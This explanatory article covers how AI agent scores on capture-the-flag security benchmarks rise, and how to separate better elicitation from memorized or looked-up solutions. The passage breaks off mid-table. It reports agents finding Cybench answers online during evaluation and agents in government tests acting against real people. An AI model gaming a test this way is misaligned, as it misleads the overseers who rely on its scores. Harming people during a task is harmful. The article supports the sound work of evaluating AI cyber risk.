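# Separating elicitation gains from memorization in rising CTF agent scores

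## What a CTF score counts, and the two things that raise it

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle in which the solver must recover a secret string, the flag, hidden in a vulnerable program, file or network service. Students and professionals have competed to solve these puzzles since the DEF CON hacker conference ran a contest in 1993. Since 2023, researchers have also given them to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, until they submit a flag or exhaust a budget. The share of challenges an agent solves is now a common measure of how well AI can attack computer systems, and developers and governments use it to help judge how dangerous a new model is.

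That share has risen fast. On one popular set, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 challenges in 2023. By December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues had an agent that solved 81 of the 85 challenges they kept from that set (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024). Some of the rise comes from using the models better, with more tools, more attempts and more room to work. Some may come from access to published solutions. Most challenges in the public test sets are years old, and players have posted solutions that a model may have read in training or may find on the web during the test.

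### One run, from prompt to flag

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of CTF contest. In attack-defense contests, teams protect their own systems while breaking into others'. In Jeopardy-style contests, the form used by the main agent test sets, teams solve separate challenges for points. These challenges usually fall into six categories: cryptography, where a flawed cipher hides the flag; forensics, where the solver recovers data from corrupted files or network captures; reverse engineering, where the solver works out what a compiled program does without its source code; binary exploitation, or "pwn", where the solver exploits errors in a running program; web security; and miscellaneous.

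*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) works through a web challenge called MOTP, from the Hong Kong contest HKCert. The target is a small website that asks for one-time passwords at login. The prompt gives the network address where the agent must capture the flag and lists the site's source files, which are on the agent's disk. The site has two weaknesses. Its source files contain a username and password, and a type-checking bug lets a visitor bypass the one-time passwords. The agent's copy of the files contains only a dummy flag. The real flag is on the server, so the agent has to find the weaknesses and then carry out a working attack.

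At each step of the run, the model receives the original prompt and its last three responses with their results. It writes a reflection on the latest result, a plan, a thought, a short log and one command. The scaffold, which is the software around the model that handles prompts, memory and tools, executes the command in an isolated Linux environment and adds the output to the model's memory. On MOTP, an agent would typically list the files, look for a possible flaw in the login code, send something to the server to test it and read the reply. To submit a flag, the agent writes an answer in place of a command, and a small program compares that answer with the stored flag. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. In this set-up, a flag that appears in a command's output also earns the point. An agent that has submitted nothing after 15 steps fails.

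An agent scores 1 for a correct flag however it got the flag, and a scoreboard adds all these solves together. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) lists the possibilities: the agent carried out an attack, worked the flag out by reasoning, read it where the environment had exposed it, remembered it, looked it up or guessed it.

### The three main public test sets

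InterCode-CTF is the oldest and easiest of these benchmarks. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues built it for *InterCode* (2023) from 100 tasks in picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. Each task has an instruction, a set of files and a hidden flag. According to Zhang and colleagues, InterCode-CTF's makers took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each task. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks, twelve of them because they depended on internet resources that had disappeared, so their percentages are out of 85 tasks rather than the original 100. Researchers still use the benchmark for weaker systems. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, applies it to language models small enough to run locally.

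NYU CTF Bench is larger and harder. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges from the archive of CSAW, New York University's annual security contest, and checked by hand that 200 of them, from the 2017 to 2023 editions, still worked. These were worth between 1 and 500 points in the contest. They include 52 cryptography and 51 reverse-engineering challenges, but only 19 in web security and 15 in forensics. When the benchmark came out in 2024, GPT-4 did best of five models but solved fewer than one in ten challenges in every category.

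Cybench is the smallest benchmark, with 40 tasks from four contests held between 2022 and 2024, and its tasks are intended to be at a professional level. Organizers usually assign points before anyone has played, so the points reflect their opinion of how hard each task is. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took during the contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The best model in their main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks.

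Solutions to most of these challenges are public. CTFs are a way of teaching security, and after a contest players post write-ups that explain how they solved a challenge and often include the flag. A single contest can have thousands of potential writers. picoCTF's 2024 edition had 46 challenges and 6,957 participants, according to *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025). Some organizers also publish solutions, and Zhang and colleagues thank all four of Cybench's source contests for releasing challenges with detailed write-ups.

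The benchmarks also publish answers, so even a challenge that no player wrote up can have a public answer. NYU CTF Bench is public, and each challenge's data file contains the flag alongside the description. The scaffold hides that field from the agent being tested, but anyone who collects web pages for training can read it. Cybench includes a solution script for every task, and its paper prints the flag for the MOTP task in full.

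### Elicitation and the counting of attempts

Elicitation is anything that improves a model's performance without changing its weights. Turtayev and colleagues began with an agent that had ten turns per task and saw only its last five exchanges and the first 500 characters of any output. They gave it the whole history, raised the output limit to 3,500 characters, and installed the security programs the model had been trying to call. They made it reply in a fixed format, so that its commands ran and its flags reached the checker in the right form. They also asked it to reason before each action, added a planning step, and eventually allowed 30 turns. Several of these changes only remove obstacles. For example, under the ten-turn limit, agents often found the flag but had no turns left to submit it.

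A larger token budget can also raise the score. The budget caps how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, an agent may use in one attempt. According to The Decoder's report on work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), extra computation helps most where agents can verify their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. CTF challenges are well suited to this kind of checking.

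Web access also belongs on the list. AISI gave its agents internet access in cyber evaluations to mirror the tools an attacker would have, then tightened that access after some agents acted against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). With internet access, an agent can also find the write-up for an old challenge.

The simplest lever is to let the agent try again. If it has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

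pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators do not know *p*. They run *n* attempts, count *c* successes, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent solves a challenge in 2 of 10 attempts, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. (Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%, but that method underestimates pass@5 on average.) Allowing five attempts instead of one almost quadruples the score without making the agent any better at a single attempt.

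Repeated attempts raise the score on a whole test set by less than this, because some challenges are harder than others. In the baseline that Turtayev and colleagues used, GPT-4 solved 47% of the tasks with one attempt and 62% with ten. If the model had a 47% chance of solving each task on every attempt, ten attempts would have solved almost all of them. Much of the set was either easy for the model or out of its reach, and repetition mostly helps with the tasks in between.

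Scoring conventions also vary enough between papers to make comparisons unreliable. Shao and colleagues count a challenge as solved if one of five attempts succeeds. Zhang and colleagues allow a single attempt in their main comparison of models and take the best of three when they compare scaffolds. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports pass@3. A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, the turn limit and the token budget.

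### Recall, lookup and ordinary knowledge

Exposure means a challenge's solution is available to the agent, either through training data or during the run. It can help in ways that look quite different, and MOTP is a convenient example.

In flag recall, the crudest kind of memorization, an agent might submit the right flag without contacting the server because the flag is stored in its weights. Turtayev and colleagues saw a hint of this when an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck and offered flags from unrelated tasks.

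The agent might instead remember how to solve the challenge but not the flag itself. If a write-up of MOTP was in its training data, it might go straight to the one file that matters and produce a working attack on the first try. Because the agent does attack the server and get the flag from it, the run can look like the work of a very good player. This makes recall of a challenge-specific solution much harder to recognize from outside than recall of a flag.

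An agent with web access can search for the challenge by name instead of relying on memory. Lee and colleagues distinguish this lookup from training contamination because it happens during the evaluation. Human players routinely search for classes of vulnerability and related cases, and they treat that as normal play, but they count it as cheating to rely on an earlier write-up instead of solving the problem.

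Finally, an agent might know from manuals and thousands of unrelated programs that careless type checks cause login bugs, and read MOTP's code with that in mind. This knowledge also came from training data, but it is the kind a security expert has, and a CTF score is supposed to measure it.

There is no sharp line between remembering a solution and learning a technique, since write-ups teach both. Developers now train on write-ups deliberately. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and finds that CTF platforms are now used for training as well as testing. One system it covers learned from 300 write-ups of challenges on HackTheBox, a platform that also supplied tasks to Cybench. Such training may make a model better at security in general, but it also shows the model the answers to any of those challenges that appear in a later test.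 A workable criterion for telling the two apart is whether the knowledge would still help if someone changed the challenge's details.

A model that has read a write-up of a challenge does not necessarily solve it from memory. It may have retained nothing usable from the write-up, or it may be able to work out the solution without it.

### Why both causes grow with time

A fixed test set becomes more exposed each year as new models are trained on more recent web data. Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests for this reason, and nearly half of Cybench's tasks appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the training data of a model built with 2025 web data could include all 40 tasks, along with the write-ups and Cybench's own solution scripts.

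Token budgets have also grown over the same period. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps per attempt, each with up to 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, for a maximum of about 120,000 tokens. The experiment behind AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* allowed 50 million, roughly four hundred times as many. AISI chose that limit to test whether newer models can use larger budgets, and found that recent models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluations allow. However, AISI caps one series of measurements at 2.5 million tokens because models would otherwise succeed too often for the measure to work, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. Still, a chart of published scores on an old test set by model release date will normally combine the effects of newer training data and looser limits with any improvement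 in the models themselves.

### What depends on the attribution

Here, "elicitation gain" means the rise in score that elicitation produces on tasks whose solutions the model has not seen. Attackers can get this gain too. On two simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. It is also inexpensive, since the average run under the 50-million-token limit cost around $10.

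A memorized flag, by contrast, is useless outside its challenge, and a memorized solution is usually not much more useful. But some Cybench tasks involve publicly catalogued flaws in real software, and a model that remembers how to exploit one of these flaws can use it against any unpatched system. Even so, the most serious risk thresholds concern new attacks, and recalling solutions from a 2019 student contest is not evidence that a model can carry those out. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

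The strongest current models do have this transferable skill. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a newly built, hardened company network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12. These results don't show how much of a given score on an old public test set reflects the same skill. That question matters most for models below that level, where a few percentage points can decide how a developer classifies a system.

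A CTF score that is too low harms different people than one that is too high. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. A developer who saw only the lower figure could release the model with weak safeguards, and the victims of attacks would be harmed. An inflated score can lead a developer to withhold a model from defenders, who could have used it to find bugs before attackers did. It also brings results close to the test set's maximum early, after which the set can no longer measure real progress. One evaluation can contain both errors if a small token budget hides ability and old challenges inflate the result. The final percentage may then look plausible only because the errors happen to offset each other.

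## Why the two causes are hard to separate

Published CTF results usually give an old score and a new one, and both elicitation and exposure to solutions have changed between them. An evaluator who could set the two independently would take two copies of a model that differ only in whether they have access to solutions for a set of challenges, and run each copy in a weak agent and in a strong one. Let Y(e,c) be the share of challenges solved, where e is 0 for weak elicitation (a single attempt, a few turns, a small token budget) and 1 for strong elicitation, and c is 0 without exposure and 1 with it. The figures in this table are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

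| | No exposure (c = 0) | Exposure (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation (e = 0) | 20% | 28% |
| Strong elicitation (e = 1) | 35% | 55% |

### Splitting the growth

From the top left of the table to the bottom right, the solve rate grows by 35 points. Strong elicitation alone adds 15 points (20 to 35), and exposure alone adds 8 (20 to 28). That makes 23, which leaves 12 points that appear only when the agent has both. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction. For any four solve rates:

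- elicitation effect = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 35 − 20 = 15
- exposure effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 28 − 20 = 8
- interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 55 − 35 − 28 + 20 = 12
- total growth = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 15 + 8 + 12 = 35

How much credit elicitation gets depends on how the 12-point interaction is assigned. Improving the agent first and then adding the solutions takes the score from 20 to 35 to 55, which credits elicitation with 15 points and exposure with 20. Adding the solutions first takes it from 20 to 28 to 55, which credits elicitation with 27 points and exposure with 8. Splitting the interaction equally gives elicitation 21 points and exposure 14, but the equal split is a convention that no experiment could show to be right or wrong.

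The figure of 15 is the elicitation gain as defined earlier, and it matters most for judging risk. The figure of 27 measures only how much the better agent raised the score on this public test set.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with pairs of risk factors, such as smoking and asbestos. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that the size and even the existence of an interaction depend on whether one adds or multiplies the effects. In the table, elicitation alone multiplies the solve rate by 1.75 and exposure alone by 1.4. Multiplying the two effects would raise the 20% baseline to 49%, leaving 6 points unexplained, compared with 12 when the effects are added. If two factors both affect an outcome, there will always be a remainder on at least one of these scales. The practical solution is to publish all four cells so that readers can calculate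 the remainder on either scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, describes a standard layout that shows the separate and joint effects side by side.

CTF evaluators rarely have scores for all four combinations of elicitation and memorization. An early score from a small agent on fresh challenges is close to Y(0,0), and a recent score from a generous set-up on the same challenges is close to Y(1,1). Very different mixes of elicitation and memorization could produce the same rise between those two scores. For a rise from 20 to 55, if the missing scores were Y(1,0) = 50 and Y(0,1) = 22, elicitation alone would explain 30 of the 35 points. If they were Y(1,0) = 24 and Y(0,1) = 48, it would explain 4.

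### How better agents make exposure worth more

The interaction need not be positive. Suppose an agent can get a flag by skill or by recall, and the two are independent. In the top row of the table, skill fails on 80% of the challenges and exposure adds 8 percentage points, so recall works on one challenge in ten. If strong elicitation improves only skill, skill then fails on 65% of the challenges, recall gets the flag on a tenth of those, and the total score is 41.5%. This is slightly below the 43% expected from adding the two effects, because the agent now has the skill to solve some challenges whose flags it could already recall.

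To reach 55%, an agent that solves 35% of the challenges by skill has to solve another 20 percentage points by recall, or about 31% of the challenges that it can't solve by skill. A large positive interaction therefore means that the stronger agent also gets more out of the published solutions. Tools, long runs and retries can all help it do so.

Tools are the clearest example, since an agent can use the same command line and internet connection to work on a challenge or to look up its answer. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation transcripts for agents that had solved Cybench challenges by finding the answers online. It found three cases with GPT-5, one with o3, and none with nine other models. The agents had found the answers using ordinary command-line and Python tools. Write-ups of the solutions were already on the web,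 but they could only affect the score of an agent that had a connection and was capable enough to find and use them. An evaluator who removes the connection to prevent this also prevents legitimate uses, such as installing a program or reading a manual.

Long runs help an agent that remembers a solution imperfectly. On MOTP, the web challenge described earlier, a model might recall which bug to use but not the exact request that triggers it. This memory is of little use in two turns, but in thirty the agent can send a request, read the error and correct the format until the attack works. The score then rises with the turn limit, as it would for an agent that discovered the bug by reading the code.

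Researchers can measure an interaction like this directly if they train the models themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test set of competition mathematics problems. They then varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Raising it from 0, which means no randomness, to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen ten copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40. How much the exposure raised scores therefore depended on a setting that an evaluator chooses at test time.

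The change in temperature also reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. Among the largest models that had seen 316 copies, it cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of around 400. If CTF agents behave similarly, random sampling should reduce recall of a short flag less than recall of a long exploit script. But these models had at most 344 million parameters and no tools. An agent with a command line doesn't need to reproduce a whole script at once, because it can write the part it remembers, run it and repair the rest.

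### Retries and recalled flags

Repeated attempts give a model more chances to remember. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of recalling a challenge's flag on each independent attempt, and no ability to solve the challenge otherwise. Over twelve attempts,

pass@12 = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^12 = 1 − 0.28 ≈ 0.72

Now suppose another model has never seen the challenge but has a method of attack that works one time in ten. Its pass@12 is also 0.72, and the two models match at every other number of attempts, because pass@k for a single challenge depends only on the chance of success. For a whole test set, the pass@k curve likewise depends only on how the chances of success are spread across the challenges. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the curve whether the flags came from skill or from memory, however precisely the curve is measured.

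Twelve attempts is a realistic number. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers and governments have used, including pass@12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and 30 attempts for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 30 attempts, a flag that a model recalls once in a hundred tries has a 26% chance of appearing at least once. In the hypothetical table, if the model had a one-in-ten chance per attempt of recalling the flag for each exposed challenge, going from one attempt to four would be enough to produce the whole interaction.

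Repeated sampling can reveal memorized text that a single run misses. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave models the first 50 tokens of a passage from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. The usual test runs the model once and always takes its most likely next token. Pythia 12B, an open model, failed this test on one passage because the correct token ranked second at a single point. With random sampling, it reproduced the full continuation 16.2% of the time, which gives an 88% chance of at least one success in twelve tries. The researchers also checked the formula for this probability against 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies matched it.

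This evidence probably overstates how easily a CTF agent recalls a flag. Hayes and colleagues prompted their models with the exact text that came before the target, whereas a CTF prompt contains the challenge description, not the opening paragraphs of a write-up. Some memorized text is also too unlikely to appear in any feasible number of retries. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) considers a sequence with a probability of 10^−21 per attempt, which can be high enough to show that a model memorized it. It calculates that a 95% chance of seeing the sequence once would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second. Retries make a difference only when recall is unreliable but likely enough to succeed within a feasible number of attempts.

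A model that recalls a flag only unreliably can still score on a CTF, because the flag checker picks out the one correct answer. Wei and colleagues note that when the check is perfect, the gains from repeated sampling depend mainly on how varied the attempts are. This applies to remembered flags as well as to attacks. But CAISI saw all 14 models in one part of its analysis try to guess Cybench flags from words in the prompt, and none ever succeeded. Extra attempts are therefore unlikely to turn up a flag that the model has neither worked out nor seen.

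Some protocols allow many answers within a single run, which has a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they didn't. On an old CTF set, the same rule would let an agent try every flag it half remembers, and the run would still count as one attempt.

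Varying the turn limit along with the number of attempts gives a little more information. An agent that recalls a flag can submit it on the first turn, so a low turn limit should barely lower its score, while an agent that has to carry out an attack will fail. But this only detects memorized flags, because an agent that remembers the method and not the flag also needs turns to carry out the attack.

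### Comparing one model with the next

The analysis so far holds the model's underlying ability fixed. In a chart of scores by release date, ability varies too, so the solve rate becomes Y(m,e,c), where m is the model. With an old and a new model, the comparison has eight cells instead of four, and the chart still shows only two of them.

Newer models usually have newer training data. The three models that Lee and colleagues tested on NYU CTF Bench had knowledge cutoffs ranging from April 2024 to early 2025. All of the benchmark's challenges predate those cutoffs, so they could all have been in the training data of all three models. Concern about this kind of contamination predates CTF agents. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey, cites earlier work in which models improved on an unchanged benchmark after an update, possibly because the update had included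 the benchmark.

Newer models also get more out of the same token budget. McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 of AISI's CTF challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The later models solved more challenges, solved them more reliably and typically used fewer tokens on those they could solve. A budget that barely limits an old model may therefore stop a new one while it is still making progress. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend in cyber ability over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

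McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets, over a wide range and under the same protocol. This stops an evaluator from mistaking a more generous set-up for a better model. But e = 1 still doesn't mean the same thing for both models, because part of the newer model's improvement is its capacity to use the extra tokens. Whether that part counts as ability or elicitation depends on how the terms are defined, and a report should state which definition it uses.

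Comparing newer models' improvement on exposed and unexposed tasks can cancel some of these changes. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming in a game engine, makes a version of this comparison using 38 tasks with a public reference solution and 46 without one. The two groups differ in difficulty, so the raw score gap between them means little. *OpenGameEval* instead measures how the gap changed from older to newer models, in nine pairs from four model families. The gap in favor of tasks without public solutions grew by 2.9 points among GPT models and 0.7 among Claude models, and shrank by 1.6 among GLM models and 5.8 among Gemini models. The uncertainty range was wide and included zero, so the test gave no sign that newer models had gained more on either group.

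Subtracting one gap from another removes a difference in difficulty only if better models improve equally on easy and hard tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models made their largest gains in reach on the harder of AISI's CTF challenges. If the unexposed challenges are also the harder ones, general progress will raise scores there most and can hide an effect of exposure. If the exposed challenges are harder, that progress can look like contamination. It can also be unclear which tasks were more exposed. The *OpenGameEval* tasks without public solutions are the older group, and their prompts and automatic checks had been public for longer.

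### What a fixed model settles

Keeping the model's weights fixed removes most of these complications. The training data and underlying ability are then the same in every run, so a change in score on the same challenges must come from the agent, its budget or chance. In AISI's test of larger token budgets, for example, AISI and the security company Irregular gave individual models, older and newer, many more tokens than usual on private tasks. Because there are no published solutions to find, such a comparison estimates the 15 points in the hypothetical table.

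The same comparison on a public test set estimates the 27 points. Wei and colleagues varied attempts, turns and prompts for a single open model, and they allowed no outside information because it would obscure what the model itself contributed. But they tested on the three main public sets, and banning outside information could not remove anything the model had already read in training. What a fixed model has memorized stays the same, but different agents can retrieve different amounts of it.

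An evaluator could run the same two agents on public and on unpublished challenges and subtract one gain from the other. In the table, this gives an interaction of 27 − 15 = 12. But the unexposed column has to use different challenges, because nobody can remove a write-up from the training data of a finished frontier model, and cutting the internet connection only prevents the agent from looking the write-up up.

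One way to test for memorization is to use unpublished challenges, but these may be harder or easier than the public ones. Lee and colleagues compared NYU CTF Bench with live competitions and say they can't cleanly separate difficulty from contamination. Another way is to rewrite a known challenge. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) changed names and inserted useless code into Python challenges while leaving the method of attack intact. An agent that remembers the method can still use it, so a steady score doesn't rule out memorization. The heavier changes also made the code harder to work with, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the original result relied on memory.

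The remaining designs use existing results. Sorting challenges by difficulty shows where scores improved, but difficulty may correlate with a challenge's age or its number of write-ups. Reading transcripts can reveal that an agent downloaded the flag or gave it without doing the work to find it. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which the agent failed to download the program it needed, called the challenge well known and produced the flag anyway. But if an agent remembers the attack and carries it out, the transcript can still look like evidence of skill.

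The table below sets out what each design holds fixed and leaves free, with the part of the hypothetical example that it would estimate.

| Design | Holds fixed | Leaves free | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: change the agent, keep the model | Weights, training data, challenges | Whether the change improves skill or access to known solutions | 27 points on exposed challenges, 15 on unexposed ones |
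| Held-out set: compare public with unpublished challenges | Model, agent, budget | Difficulty and style of the challenges | 55 − 35 = 20 points, if both sets are equally hard |
| Rewriting: alter the surface of a known challenge | Model, agent, method of attack | Memory of the method; difficulty added by the changes | The part of those 20 points that depends on surface details |
| Difficulty breakdown: sort results by how hard challenges are | Difficulty within each group | Age of the challenges and number of write-ups | Where the 35 points of growth fall, but not their cause |
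| Transcript audit: trace how each flag was found | The runs themselves, including model and agent | Remembered methods that look like skill | The visible route behind each solve in the 55% |

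## Experiments that change the agent and keep the model fixed

Most experiments of this kind use InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school tasks from picoCTF. The best-known one raised the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from 26 to 79, out of 85.

### The InterCode-CTF record

The original 2023 agent ran GPT-4 in a command-line shell and solved 40 of the 100 tasks. It solved 20 of the 33 general-skills tasks, but only 4 of 19 in cryptography and none of the 4 in binary exploitation. Milner and colleagues note that it struggled with challenges that needed several steps of investigation. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, which suggested that language models were poor at hacking. That September, Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent built around interactive tools. In December, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research solved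 81 of 85 with a simpler design.

These results (40%, 30%, 72% and 95%) don't form a growth curve, partly because their denominators differ. When Turtayev and colleagues reran the original ten-step design with GPT-4, it again solved 40 tasks, which is 47% of 85. Dropping 15 broken tasks had raised the score by 7 points with no improvement in the agent. EnIGMA's 72 solves correspond to between 57 and 72 of the same 85 tasks (67% to 85%), depending on how many of the 15 dropped tasks it had solved. The models also changed between results, and Palisade's final score allowed five attempts per task.

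### How Palisade raised the score

With the original ten-step agent and one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks, GPT-4o solved 26 and o1-preview solved 49. Turtayev and colleagues then allowed up to ten attempts per task, resetting the agent and its environment each time. GPT-4 solved 13 more tasks, and GPT-4o solved 17 more, rising from 30% to 50%. They skipped this step for o1-preview because of the cost.

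They then used their logs to choose the repairs described earlier, giving the agent the full history, longer outputs, the missing programs, a fixed reply format (GPT-4o's "structured output" feature) and, at this stage, two extra turns. They still capped outputs because about one in ten was too long for the model's context window. They also moved the agent to Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. They left out interactive programs such as text editors, although EnIGMA's makers had credited interactive tools with much of their success.

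Turtayev and colleagues next changed how the agent organized its work. In Plan&Solve, the agent lists the files, writes a plan and revises it before the sixth turn. In ReAct, it writes a thought before each command, and GPT-4o reached 83% this way with ten turns per task. The final agent, ReAct&Plan, combined the two. It had 30 turns, five attempts and one planning step before turn 12, done by o1-preview, and it solved 81 tasks. They also tried Tree of Thoughts, which did no better. In that design, the agent proposes five commands at each step, tries each one from the same starting point and keeps the two most promising.

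The agent that solved 81 tasks used o1-preview for planning, so the model was not held fixed. Turtayev and colleagues also ran the final agent with GPT-4o doing its own planning, and it solved 79 tasks, up from 26 with the same weights. Ten attempts with the original agent had produced 17 of those 53 extra solves. The other 36 required the new tools, prompts, history and turn limit, since the final agent had only half as many attempts.

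This gain is large partly because the starting agent was so limited. When an agent can read only the first 500 characters of a file, its score is weak evidence of the model's ability. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a similar case from programming, where scaffolds are usually called harnesses. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

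### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues took the final agent and changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, of 85 | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 (95%) | |
| GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 (83%) | 10 |
| Original command parsing in place of structured output | 73 (85%) | 8 |
| 10 turns in place of 30 | 77 (90%) | 4 |
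| 10-second limit on each command in place of 5 minutes | 78 (91%) | 3 |
| No added packages | 78 (91%) | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 (91%) | 3 |
| Planning by GPT-4o in place of o1-preview | 79 (92%) | 2 |

The largest loss came from using a weaker model, which isn't a change in elicitation. Removing structured output lost 8 tasks, removing the extra turns lost 4, and removing the longer time limit, the packages or the planning step lost 3 each, for a total of 21. The final agent's score was 55 tasks higher than GPT-4o's first single-attempt score. Some of the difference comes from parts that nobody removed, including the full history, the written thoughts and the repeated attempts. But even if every part had been tested this way, the losses wouldn't have to add up to the total gain.

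An example with two parts is enough to show why. Let T be the total gain from having both parts, and let I be their interaction, calculated the same way as for elicitation and exposure.

- sum of the losses when each part is removed from the full agent = T + I
- sum of the gains when each part is added to the bare agent = T − I

The losses from removing each part add up to the total only if the interaction, I, is zero. If the parts can substitute for each other, I is negative and the sum understates the total. If each part depends on the other, I is positive and the sum counts some solves twice.

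Both cases appear in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, which describes CTFAgent, an agent with two added modules. One supplies better tools and a live connection to the target, and the other retrieves hints from a store of techniques. On InterCode-CTF, GPT-4 Turbo solved 39 tasks in the original framework, 59 with only the tools module, 61 with only retrieval and 73 with both. Removing retrieval from the full agent loses 14 solves and removing the tools module loses 12. These losses sum to 26, while the total gain is 34, so the interaction is −8 and the modules partly substitute for each other. On the harder NYU CTF Bench, the four counts are 8, 13, 8 and 18. There the losses sum to 15, more than the total gain of 10, because retrieval added nothing by itself but added five solves once the agent had the tools module.

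These figures are rough. Each comes from one run, and the score with neither module comes from an older framework that also differed in other ways. The NYU count is given as 13, but the percentage beside it implies 15. The interaction is positive with either number.

In Palisade's case, allowing five attempts per task probably hid some of each component's value. An agent without its planning step may fail a task twice and solve it on the third try, and the table would then show no loss. The agent was also close to the maximum score, where many tasks are easy enough to solve with any one component removed.

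Small losses may also be due to chance. If a removal makes no difference and three tasks change outcome between two runs, all three will change in the same direction one time in four (2 × 0.5³). Four of the losses in the table are of three tasks or fewer. For the eight tasks lost without structured output, the same calculation gives less than 1%, although the evidence is weaker if the agent also gained some tasks, since eight is a net figure.

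Liu and Han measured this kind of noise. They ran seven models in three commercial or open-source coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13%, whether they switched harnesses or reran the same one. They calculate that an experiment with that many tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Components with statistically significant effects can still be hard to rank by importance. In *YouRA* (2026), a study of an automated research agent, removing any one of four components lowered the score significantly, but the sample was too small to show which mattered most.

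### Five ways to improve one open model

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with a little computing power and no outside help. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in the agent that came with NYU CTF Bench. After dropping ten faulty InterCode-CTF tasks, they split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. With 20 rounds per attempt, the unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks on the first try.

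The first method gives the agent more attempts, and the second gives it more rounds. In the third, prompt refinement, the model reads the transcript of its latest failure and writes advice for its next attempt. In the fourth, workflow refinement, the model rewrites the code that controls the agent, and the attacker keeps the version that does best on the development tasks. The fifth, self-training, changes the model's weights by fine-tuning it on 33 of its own successful development runs, so only the other four methods keep the model fixed.

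The best method raised the agent's score from an average of slightly less than 58% to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. It used 8 hours of computing on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36.

| Method | Attempts per task | Average solved, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
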